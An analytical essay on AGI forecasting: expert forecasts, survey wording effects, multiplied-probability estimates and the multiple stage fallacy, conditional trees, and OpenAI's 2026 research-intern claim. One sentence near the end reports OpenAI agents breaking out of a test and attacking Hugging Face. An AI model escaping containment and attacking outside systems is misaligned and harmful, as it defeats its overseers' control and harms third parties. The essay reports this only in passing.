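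The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has published several more forecasts. *Paul Christiano* (2026) includes one by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) includes those of Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel gives his own date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
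|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nothing slows development |
| Kokotajlo | AIs more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
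| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 if it happens |

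Only Kokotajlo and Erdil, in their debate, forecast the same event by the same date, so theirs is the one clear disagreement in the table. The other forecasts' targets differ too much to compare the dates directly. Hassabis has proposed an especially demanding test of AGI, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 has to work out general relativity. An AI could do most office jobs and still fail this test. The expert panel's definition is the most detailed, but it still depends on judgement, because more than half the panellists must agree that AGI exists.

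Several of the nearest dates, those from Lifland and colleagues and from Christiano, also assume that companies and governments don't slow AI down. A full arrival forecast has to include the futures in which they do. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2028 a 50% chance without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Her arrival forecast should then be 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Quoting the 50% as her full forecast makes AGI by 2028 sound more likely than she believes it is.

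### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The largest test of how much the definition matters was a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

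| | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Like Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters in Istanbul, the researchers as a group gave answers that are hard to reconcile.

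Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents to the questions about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instruction not to. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

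A smaller change in wording also changed the forecasts. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, as in "when will the chance reach 50%?" The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, as in "how likely is this within 20 years?" For machines that can do every task, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The published date of 2047 weights the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

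Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That looks like a real change of opinion, since the questions stayed the same. But the change is smaller than the difference between the two ways of asking for a date, and much smaller than the difference between the dates for tasks and occupations. So surveys like this are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of when AI will arrive. Milestone surveys have part of the same problem, since people who were asked about fixed years tended to give later dates for milestones too, both in this survey and in earlier ones.

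### Whether AGI is an event at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly, think better wording wouldn't help. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that they expect AGI to be impossible to observe and to have no immediate effect, unlike the atomic bomb, to which people often compare it. Nobody could miss the first nuclear explosion, and the bomb changed world politics at once.

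They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a problem with each. Some definitions are about effects, such as OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could settle it. Others are about whether an AI understands and reasons as people do, which nobody can observe directly. The most common kind uses test scores, and developers can build AI that scores well but isn't much use in the real world.

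They think even an agreed threshold would not help anyone decide what to do. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity, computers and the internet did, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

This objection is stronger against forecasts of AGI than against forecasts of transformative AI, because people would eventually notice that AI had transformed society, though perhaps only years afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to forecasting arrival themselves, since they expect the economic effects to take decades.

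They allow for one important exception. If AI could improve itself without limit, progress in AI methods might speed up abruptly, and they want early warning systems for that. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) still maintained that no lab achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he said his general view of AI holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and that people should take self-improving AI seriously. By the AI Futures Project's forecasts, that exception could apply as early as 2027.

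An early warning system has to track something specific, and AGI is too vague for that, which is an argument for milestones. Sarma and colleagues, who weren't responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, also think that AGI is a family of related ideas with no single threshold. They recommend tracking several indicators at once, such as time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' reports of how much AI helps them, because each is unreliable alone. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants direct tests of what AI can do for a similar reason, which is that AI can be powerful in some ways and weak in others. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he warns that it may already have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

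Concrete milestones give people something precise to check, but Ord's reply to his reader applies to them too. An official who learns that AI can now complete software projects lasting several weeks still has to estimate how long until AI can take over, or put half the population out of work. That estimate is an arrival forecast with a target as vague as before.

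## How required steps and possible paths lower a forecast's probability

One way to make that estimate is to list everything that still has to happen first, give each item a probability, and multiply. If the list is long, the answer will be low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and got 0.4%. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Neither was sceptical of AGI in general. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had researched alternatives to the silicon transistor, and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK.

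### Ten requirements for 2043

The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already in use on a large scale by 2043. They set human cost at $25 an hour, including a share of the training and a robot body where the job needs one. That price is generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less, but the rest of the definition is strict. An AI that talked as well as any person, advised governments and wrote best-sellers wouldn't count if it cost too much to run.

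The 0.4% probability is for a harder target than transformative AI, which could arrive by speeding up a few sciences. The probability of transformative AI could therefore be much higher.

| Requirement | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
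| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The multiplication is correct. The probability of meeting all of the first five requirements is 1.06%, and the chance of avoiding all five derailments is about 38%, so the total is 0.40%.

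Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the step about cost the lowest probability, partly because they estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. That is at least 100,000 times as many as Ajeya Cotra had assumed in a well-known report, which they thought treated neurons as too simple. Researchers had needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate a single neuron, and a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire, so it computes much more often than it fires. On 2023 chips, that much computation would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost would have to fall about 100,000-fold.

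They expected better chips to provide a factor of 10 to 100. Software would have to provide the rest, by doing human work with far less computation than a brain uses. They had little idea how much AGI would need, so they spread their probability evenly over a huge range, from a 100,000th of a brain to 100,000 brains. Combining the two uncertainties on a grid gave 16%. (The grid is coarse. It adds up to 16% only if the cells that come out at exactly $25 an hour count as failures. Counting them as successes gives about 25%, and a final answer of 0.6%.)

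The learning requirement exists because people acquire skills slowly. A skilled job can take up to thirty years of trial and error to learn, and an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés, improving after each one, any faster than a person can. An AI that appeared in 2035 and learned at a human pace would therefore come too late. To speed up learning, developers would need realistic simulations, huge recordings of people at work, or many copies of an AI that pool their experience.

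For chips and electricity, they considered needs ranging from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion, and thought the lowest need was almost certain to be met and the highest almost impossible to meet. The figure for war combines a 40% chance of a severe war, most likely over Taiwan, with a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline.

### What later evidence can change

The 60% estimate for algorithms rested partly on slow progress with walking robots, self-driving cars, radiology and simulated worms, and on how unreliable GPT-4 was. Progress in software bears directly on this estimate, and Greenblatt found that by April 2026 AIs could often do months of easily checked software work. With 17 years left, a 40% chance that the algorithms will still be missing in 2043 now looks too high. The same evidence bears less strongly on the estimate for learning, because software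 gives an AI quick, easy feedback that a job like running a summer camp doesn't.

The cost requirement can be checked against the price of having AI do an hour's worth of human work, and a fall in that price counts whether it comes from better chips or more efficient software. Once an AI does a particular job for less than $25 an hour, the requirement is met for that job, and no estimate of the brain's computation is needed. Data on chips alone test a narrower claim, that a dollar will buy 10 to 100 times as much computation after about fifteen years. The next requirement can be checked against chip production. In early 2023, by their estimate, Nvidia was making the equivalent of about a million of its A100 chips a year.

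If someone considers algorithms, learning and cost settled and sets them to 100%, the other seven requirements still give a probability of only 10%. Halving every risk of derailment raises this to about 18%. Most of the remaining doubt is about robots and about building enough chips and power plants. Progress in software affects these only if AI speeds up those industries too.

### Is the method a trick?

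Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves raised the objection that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They checked whether they had ignored alternative routes or failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps, and concluded that they had done neither.

They answered that their requirements are too general to exclude any alternative route. "Algorithms for transformative AGI" covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. The only technology they insisted on was the silicon transistor, which they thought had a better than 99% chance of remaining the basis of AI until 2043. Six major improvements to transistors had taken between 12 and about 40 years to go from prototype to mass production, so a replacement by 2043 would already have to exist in a laboratory, and they thought no candidate was close.

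They said they had estimated the conditional probabilities by imagining a world already on the way to AGI. In that world, people build chip factories and power plants much faster than they otherwise would. But governments are also more likely to regulate, and a rival country that expects AGI to ruin its economy is more likely to attack. So assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded can lower the probability of a later step as well as raise it.

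"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" also applies its method to 2100 and gets a probability of 41%. With that much time, slow learning no longer matters, factories are almost certain to catch up, and a war would have to delay AGI for decades to make a difference. The result shows that the method doesn't always give tiny probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the estimates for 2043 are accurate.

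### The multiple stage fallacy

In 2016, Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy", a mistake he thought people often make when they forecast by multiplying the probabilities of required steps. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

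Yudkowsky's first complaint is that forecasters multiply the wrong probabilities. They estimate how likely each stage looks today, when they should estimate how likely it would be if every earlier stage had gone well. Even people who know this don't adjust enough, because imagining that four earlier stages succeeded changes their minds much less than seeing it happen would. Forecasters also forget that there may be another way to reach a stage.

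People also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can push the final probability towards zero, which is tempting for somebody who already wants a low one. A 74% chance of passing two stages requires about 90% for one and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky remarks that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market to back them up.

Underestimating each step's probability lowers the overall forecast more as the number of steps grows. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 60% chance. A cautious forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80%, and assigns that to every step, gets about 11%, so her caution makes her too confident that the chain will fail.

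Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death through cryonics will ever live again. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probabilities were conditional. For instance, the probability he gave for his cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed. He said he had left out other routes to revival because he thought them far less likely than the main one. He also said that he had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up.

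But Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to reason as though the earlier steps had already happened, and he saw this as a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He had tried to do it, reasoning that if anyone got as far as simulating a frozen brain, computers would probably be cheap by then, so the cost of the simulation was unlikely to stop them. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

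He still thought the method was good because it makes people think through the steps. Businesses use it to predict how many visitors will end up buying something, and he said this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison is less helpful for AI, because a business can measure each step on thousands of customers, while nobody has ever watched a society go from AGI algorithms to cheap robots. Kaufman also pointed out that two alleged failures can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts, and asked for more examples.

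Nobody disputes the chain rule. If every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, the product is correct, however small. Forecasters make mistakes when they treat optional steps as required or don't fully account for the success of earlier steps when estimating later ones.

The 2043 estimate allows for more alternative paths than critics of the method might expect. It adds up the probabilities of every combination of chip and software improvements that would make AI cheap enough, rather than requiring a particular improvement in each, so good software can make up for disappointing chips. Its assumption that a transformation requires robots is more doubtful, but it lets readers who disagree set the probability of that step to 100%.

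"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is weaker in how it conditions its probabilities. Its estimates of the risks from war, pandemic and depression assume that AGI would arrive in the last five years before the deadline, which leaves almost two decades for something to go wrong. If AGI arrived in 2030, most of those years would no longer add to the risk. The paper acknowledges this and advises people who expect AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower estimates of derailment. But a single list of fixed probabilities can't show that fast early progress would reduce several of the later risks at once.

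They also come close to endorsing the habit of choosing middling probabilities. Six of their ten figures lie between 40% and 70%. In an appendix they argue that nobody should be too confident about any one path, and that the chance of transformative AGI is therefore probably low. The ten figures would need a geometric mean of about 79% for their product to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Humility alone isn't enough to judge whether averages that high are overconfident, because that depends on the steps.

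### Adding up too many routes

The opposite mistake is to add up the chances of many alternative routes. The chance that at least one works is at most the sum, and equals it only if no two can both work. Kaufman describes someone who puts war with Russia at 50%, war with China at 50%, and war of any kind also at 50%. Those figures are consistent only if both wars happen or neither does.

Suppose a forecaster thinks of ten routes to transformative AI by 2035 and gives each a 10% chance. The sum is 100%, which would make arrival certain. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

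1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Suppose instead that all ten routes depend on the same missing insight, which has a 20% chance of coming in time. If it does, each route has a 50% chance of working. Each one still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 20%. So Karnofsky's point that there are many possible paths is much stronger if the paths could fail for different reasons.

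Middling probabilities cause trouble here too. Someone who never goes below 5% can make anything look certain by naming twenty ways it could happen.

A list of possible futures can mislead in either direction, because its length depends on how finely the author divides up the future. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe 20 futures without transformative AGI by 2043 and two with it, which might suggest a starting estimate of 2/22, or 9%. They acknowledge that someone else could have described two failures and 20 successes and started from 91%.

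### How many paths are there?

Ten milestones that may or may not happen by some date have 2^10, or 1,024, possible outcomes. If all ten happen, they can do so in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, different orders. If each milestone can happen in any of five years or not at all, there are about 60 million possibilities, even ignoring the order within a year.

This is a good reason not to expect any exact path to come true. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that transformative AI will arrive, since that might happen in hundreds of the 1,024 outcomes. The outcomes also aren't equally likely, and many of them may be impossible.

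Prerequisites rule out a large share of the possible orders and outcomes. If one milestone can't happen before another, half the orders and a quarter of the outcomes are impossible. Suppose the ten milestones form two chains of five, one for software and one for robots, and each chain has to happen in order. The two chains can still interleave, but only 252 orders and 36 outcomes remain. With a single chain of ten, there is one order and 11 outcomes, since only the number of milestones reached can vary.

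Different routes can also pass through the same milestone. AI might learn to do AI research because companies made today's systems bigger, because somebody found a better way for AIs to learn, or because people managed to simulate a human brain. With five routes to automated research and four from there to transformative AI, there are 20 complete paths. A forecaster doesn't need 20 probabilities, though. If M is automated AI research by 2032 and T is transformative AI by 2035, then

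P(T) = P(M) × P(T given M) + P(not M) × P(T given not M)

If milestone M has a 50% chance of being reached on time, and transformative AI (T) has a 70% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't, the total probability of T is 0.35 + 0.05, or 40%. The 0.05 covers every route to T that bypasses the milestone or reaches it late, including routes nobody has thought of.

Forecasting a shared milestone M works best when it doesn't matter much how the world reached M. If simulated brains would transform society much more slowly than language models would, the forecaster should treat those two kinds of automated research separately. Otherwise she can ignore the differences between the routes.

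### Ten milestones that share a pace

In the two-world example, each milestone had a 95% chance in the fast world and 35% in the slow one, or 65% overall. Suppose there are ten of them. Someone who treats them as independent would calculate

0.65^10 ≈ 0.013

or 1.3%. But they aren't independent, because all ten depend on which world the forecaster is in. The correct calculation is

0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.35^10 ≈ 0.30

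or 30%, more than twenty times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the fast world, since ten successes in the slow world are almost impossible. A single outcome out of 1,024 has 30% of the probability.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions each milestone's probability on success at the earlier ones. The first milestone has a 65% chance. The second has a 79% chance given success at the first, the third has 88% given the first two, and the fourth has 92% given the first three. By the sixth, the conditional probability is almost 95%. A forecaster who uses 65% for every milestone makes the mistake Yudkowsky accused Silver of making, and one who stops at 80% because anything higher feels overconfident still ends up with a forecast that is far too low.

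The shared pace also makes the first milestone worth watching:

| Chance of arriving on time | Independent milestones | Shared pace |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1.3% | 30% |
| The other nine, if the first is on time | 2.1% | 46% |
| The other nine, if the first is late | 2.1% | 4.5% |

Each milestone has a 65% chance in both columns. If the milestones are independent, the result of the first doesn't change the chance of reaching the other nine. If they depend on a shared pace of progress, one early result can raise the chance of reaching all the rest to 46% or cut it to 4.5%.

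Dependence between milestones makes a long path less improbable and also makes the early milestones better evidence about the later ones. A sceptic therefore can't consistently multiply ten probabilities as if they were nearly independent and also treat one missed milestone as strong evidence that the later ones will be late. Anyone who thinks early milestones are strong evidence about later ones has to accept that a detailed path may be much more likely than it looks. Even so, the path's 30% probability is less than half the 65% probability of any single milestone.

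For the 2043 estimate, the important question is whether algorithms, chips, robots and factories tend to advance together. The most obvious reason they might is that AI itself could speed up work on the rest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that it would do so in time. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fuelled them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, yet neither caused a sudden explosion of growth. They argued that chip research is short of money rather than clever people, so an AGI that costs as much as a clever person wouldn't speed it up much. They also expected the first AGIs to be unreliable and very expensive.

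That argument is weaker if AI becomes cheap before it can do every job. An AI that could do most engineering for a few dollars an hour, but couldn't yet work in a kitchen, wouldn't meet their definition but could still speed up chip design and robotics. However, building a factory would still require waiting for concrete to set, and some of their other risks, such as a natural pandemic, have little to do with the pace of AI.

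### Keeping only the informative branches

If milestones are useful because of what they reveal, forecasters could choose them on that basis. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this at the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. To build a conditional tree, forecasters start with a distant outcome, add a few earlier events, and estimate the probability of the outcome given each event. As with a milestone list, they don't have to claim that all the events will happen.

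Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, not the arrival of transformative AI, but their method of choosing questions would work for either.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records at forecasting a wide range of events. In interviews of about an hour, each person first gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would change that probability a lot at several dates, often 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

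McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. That was far too many for a complete tree, since 75 yes-or-no questions have more than 10^22 combinations of answers. Eight superforecasters therefore spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used the results to pick a small set for more careful forecasts, at about 20 minutes a question. The superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers for the four questions that seemed most useful, compared with the 1,024 combinations that ten questions would have had.

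The team ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast of the final outcome. A question scores low if it asks about an event that would change her forecast completely but almost certainly won't happen, or about a likely event that would hardly change it. The final score is the percentage of her uncertainty that the answer should remove on average. On a scale like this, learning whether the first milestone in the two-world example happens removes about 11% of the uncertainty about transformative AI by 2035.

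| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| How large is revenue from deep learning? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Do researchers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI? | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
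| Does a computer pass the Turing test in a well-known bet? | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

The comparison included ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and nine of the 13 questions from the interviews were more informative than any of them. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. People on forecasting sites choose questions for many reasons, including that the events matter in themselves, so the popular questions weren't chosen to be good indicators of extinction. Still, a popular milestone can evidently be a poor indicator. Even the best question was expected to remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, so most of it would remain after a few answers.

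The results are fragile. Only eight superforecasters took part, and a single extreme answer could push a question to the top. For every question, at least one person thought the answer would reveal little or nothing. The one-minute forecasts predicted the careful ones poorly, so the team may have discarded good questions at the start. Superforecasters, who all thought extinction very unlikely, preferred questions about concrete harm, while the more worried experts also valued questions about advanced capabilities and whether AI does what its developers intend.

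A question's wording could even change whether an event raised or lowered the forecast. The experts thought extinction more likely if AI systems had already cut many people off from voting or their money. But in a related study, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a similar group thought extinction less likely after AI had killed many people or caused great damage, mostly because they expected society to react. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the difference may be chance. Still, it is a good reason to ask for both conditional probabilities, with the event and without it, before calling any event a warning sign.

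The researchers also checked that each person's answers were consistent. If someone gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, that path alone contributes 2%, so she can't put extinction at 1% overall. The survey software flagged such conflicts and prompted respondents to revise their answers. The same check would catch a forecaster whose probability for transformative AI was lower than her probability for one path to it.

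So far the scores measure only how much people expect to change their minds. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of questions, anyone can forecast extinction and the four most informative indicators, and give separate probabilities of extinction if each indicator happens and if it doesn't. The first indicators resolve in 2030, when the researchers can check whether forecasters update as much as they said they would.

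## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

Checkpoints, policy triggers and conditional forecasts are only useful if people can tell when a milestone has been reached. OpenAI declared two milestones in the first week of September 2026. On 3 September it released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work", but there is no agreed list of that work or test for it, so outsiders had little to check the claim against.

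Three days later OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. This claim is easier to examine because the company had named a target date eleven months earlier and now published a definition and some measurements.

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written recap, he added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and that the company might totally fail to achieve this.

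Altman didn't say what an intern-level assistant would have to do. By March 2026 the goal was more specific. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described a system that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

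The "few days" standard had been public for six months, so OpenAI didn't invent it for the announcement. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive. Because it says only "including", a system could qualify by finishing a few longer tasks among many short ones. The definition also omits the hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which a reader in 2025 might have taken as a condition.

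Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points to three qualifiers that make the goal easier to meet: the tasks are well defined, a person directs the work, and the work lasts days rather than months. OpenAI's reading of the goal is reasonable, since human interns need direction too. But someone who heard Altman in 2025 could just as reasonably have expected an assistant that takes a loosely worded question and works on it for a summer.

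### What the measurements cover

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours. The organisation would reach about that level if every researcher left one agent running day and night.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported more than three days of research "output" for each human day. OpenAI had only measured effort, so an agent that spends the night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finishes a project.

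Several of the other figures also measure what goes into research. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power by then. Researchers were adding code faster, but that doesn't always lead to more finished work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

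The success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But in the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

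Tasks of that length would take a person at most one working day, but the definition mentions tasks of a few days. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably needed at least as much help with longer tasks. Such help is compatible with "under human direction", but if Altman had promised an intern that could work for three days unaided, these figures would be poor evidence that OpenAI had built one.

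The success rates also cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which probably excludes many open-ended research questions. Researchers choose what to delegate, so if they give agents only the work that agents do well, the success rate overstates what agents could do across all research. The trend understates the improvement in agents if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve.

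People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measurements do, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take more of the researchers' time.

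OpenAI probably had a system that met the company's own definition by September 2026, since the definition is loose and the agents were doing a lot of work. The evidence that it had what people in 2025 understood by an "intern" is much weaker.

### A forecast that is also a plan

OpenAI said it published the figures so that the public can understand how AI is speeding up research inside the companies and have a say in how the technology develops. It also hopes that other companies will publish similar data and that the field will agree on standard measurements. It thinks governments should require companies to track their progress towards AI that develops its own successors.

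Still, as Gear Live objected, OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured it and announced the result itself. Kahn wrote that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics". A company may want to declare success early to impress investors and recruits. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may also be reluctant to share this kind of data for fear of regulation or damage to their reputation, and the same fears could lead a company to understate its progress. They recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make predictions about, but the companies hold the best data. An outside judge therefore needs access to that data and permission to publish. METR's estimate of how much AI accelerates research, for example, is partly redacted.

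Meeting the September date is also weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI could assign people and chips to the intern and decide when to announce it. Altman called the 2025 dates goals and said they were the "core thrust" of the company's research programme, although The Information called them a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported them alongside the company's spending plans. Meeting the date showed both that the plan was feasible and that OpenAI had stuck to it.

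The same is true of a miss. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, and hopes that they do. Suppose there is a 70% chance that OpenAI pursues the March 2028 goal at full speed and a 60% chance that it succeeds if it does, and that it can't succeed otherwise. (These numbers are invented.) Then

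P(goal met) = 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

and the chance of a miss is 58%. Just over half of that, 30 percentage points, comes from OpenAI slowing down. Someone who saw only the missed date couldn't tell whether automated research had turned out to be harder than expected or whether the company had chosen to wait.

It is also unclear what would count as success in 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying the goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by then "and define what that means". Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In Heaven's article, Pachocki imagines a whole research lab in a data centre. OpenAI could build the system Kahn describes years before the lab Pachocki imagines.

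### Newman's tests for a milestone

In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), published well before OpenAI set its goals, the software engineer Steve Newman proposed four requirements meant to avoid such arguments. A good milestone should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. It should indicate a real effect on the economy and society. It should measure what people care about instead of something easier to test. And it should have no "degenerate" solutions, which meet the wording of the milestone but not its intent.

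Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book written by a simple program called Racter. It would have met the milestone "first published book by an AI", though it was mostly nonsense that nobody would have published if a person had written it. Milestones worded as "the first time an AI does X" are especially vulnerable to degenerate solutions, because they can be met through a single fluke or one lenient judgment.

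Easier substitutes cause a different problem, because an AI can succeed at them by methods that don't work elsewhere. People treated chess as a test of reasoning until programs played it well by searching through moves. GPT-4 passed the bar exam while lacking skills that a lawyer needs, such as a reliable memory and sticking to known facts. Newman observes that progress on artificial tasks like these has often beaten expectations, while progress on self-driving cars has consistently fallen short of them. He doesn't think this is a coincidence, because leaving out most of the world makes an exam or a chess game easy to score and also lets such methods succeed.

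Three examples are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to prefer real work with money at stake. Newman suggested many milestones of this kind, including fixing open-source software, doing freelance jobs and acting as an executive assistant, but most of them had a further problem, which he calls self-pollution. Suppose the milestone is that AI can resolve half of the open requests for improvements to open-source software. Once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests. The ones still open will be the ones AI can't do, so its score could stay near zero however much it improves.

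One workaround is to measure the share of *completed* requests that AI resolved without help. This avoids the problem, but it measures the combined effect of all the AI tools in use, and does so with a delay. It also can't be used to test a new model.

OpenAI's intern milestone does fairly well on some of these tests, since the tasks are real research that the company would otherwise pay people to do. But its definition is unclear, and a few lucky successes on multi-day tasks might be enough to meet it. Self-pollution will affect the 2028 goal too. As agents take over the easier research, people will be left with the tasks that agents can't do. A survey of researchers might then find AI failing at most of their remaining work, even after it had automated most of what they did in 2025.

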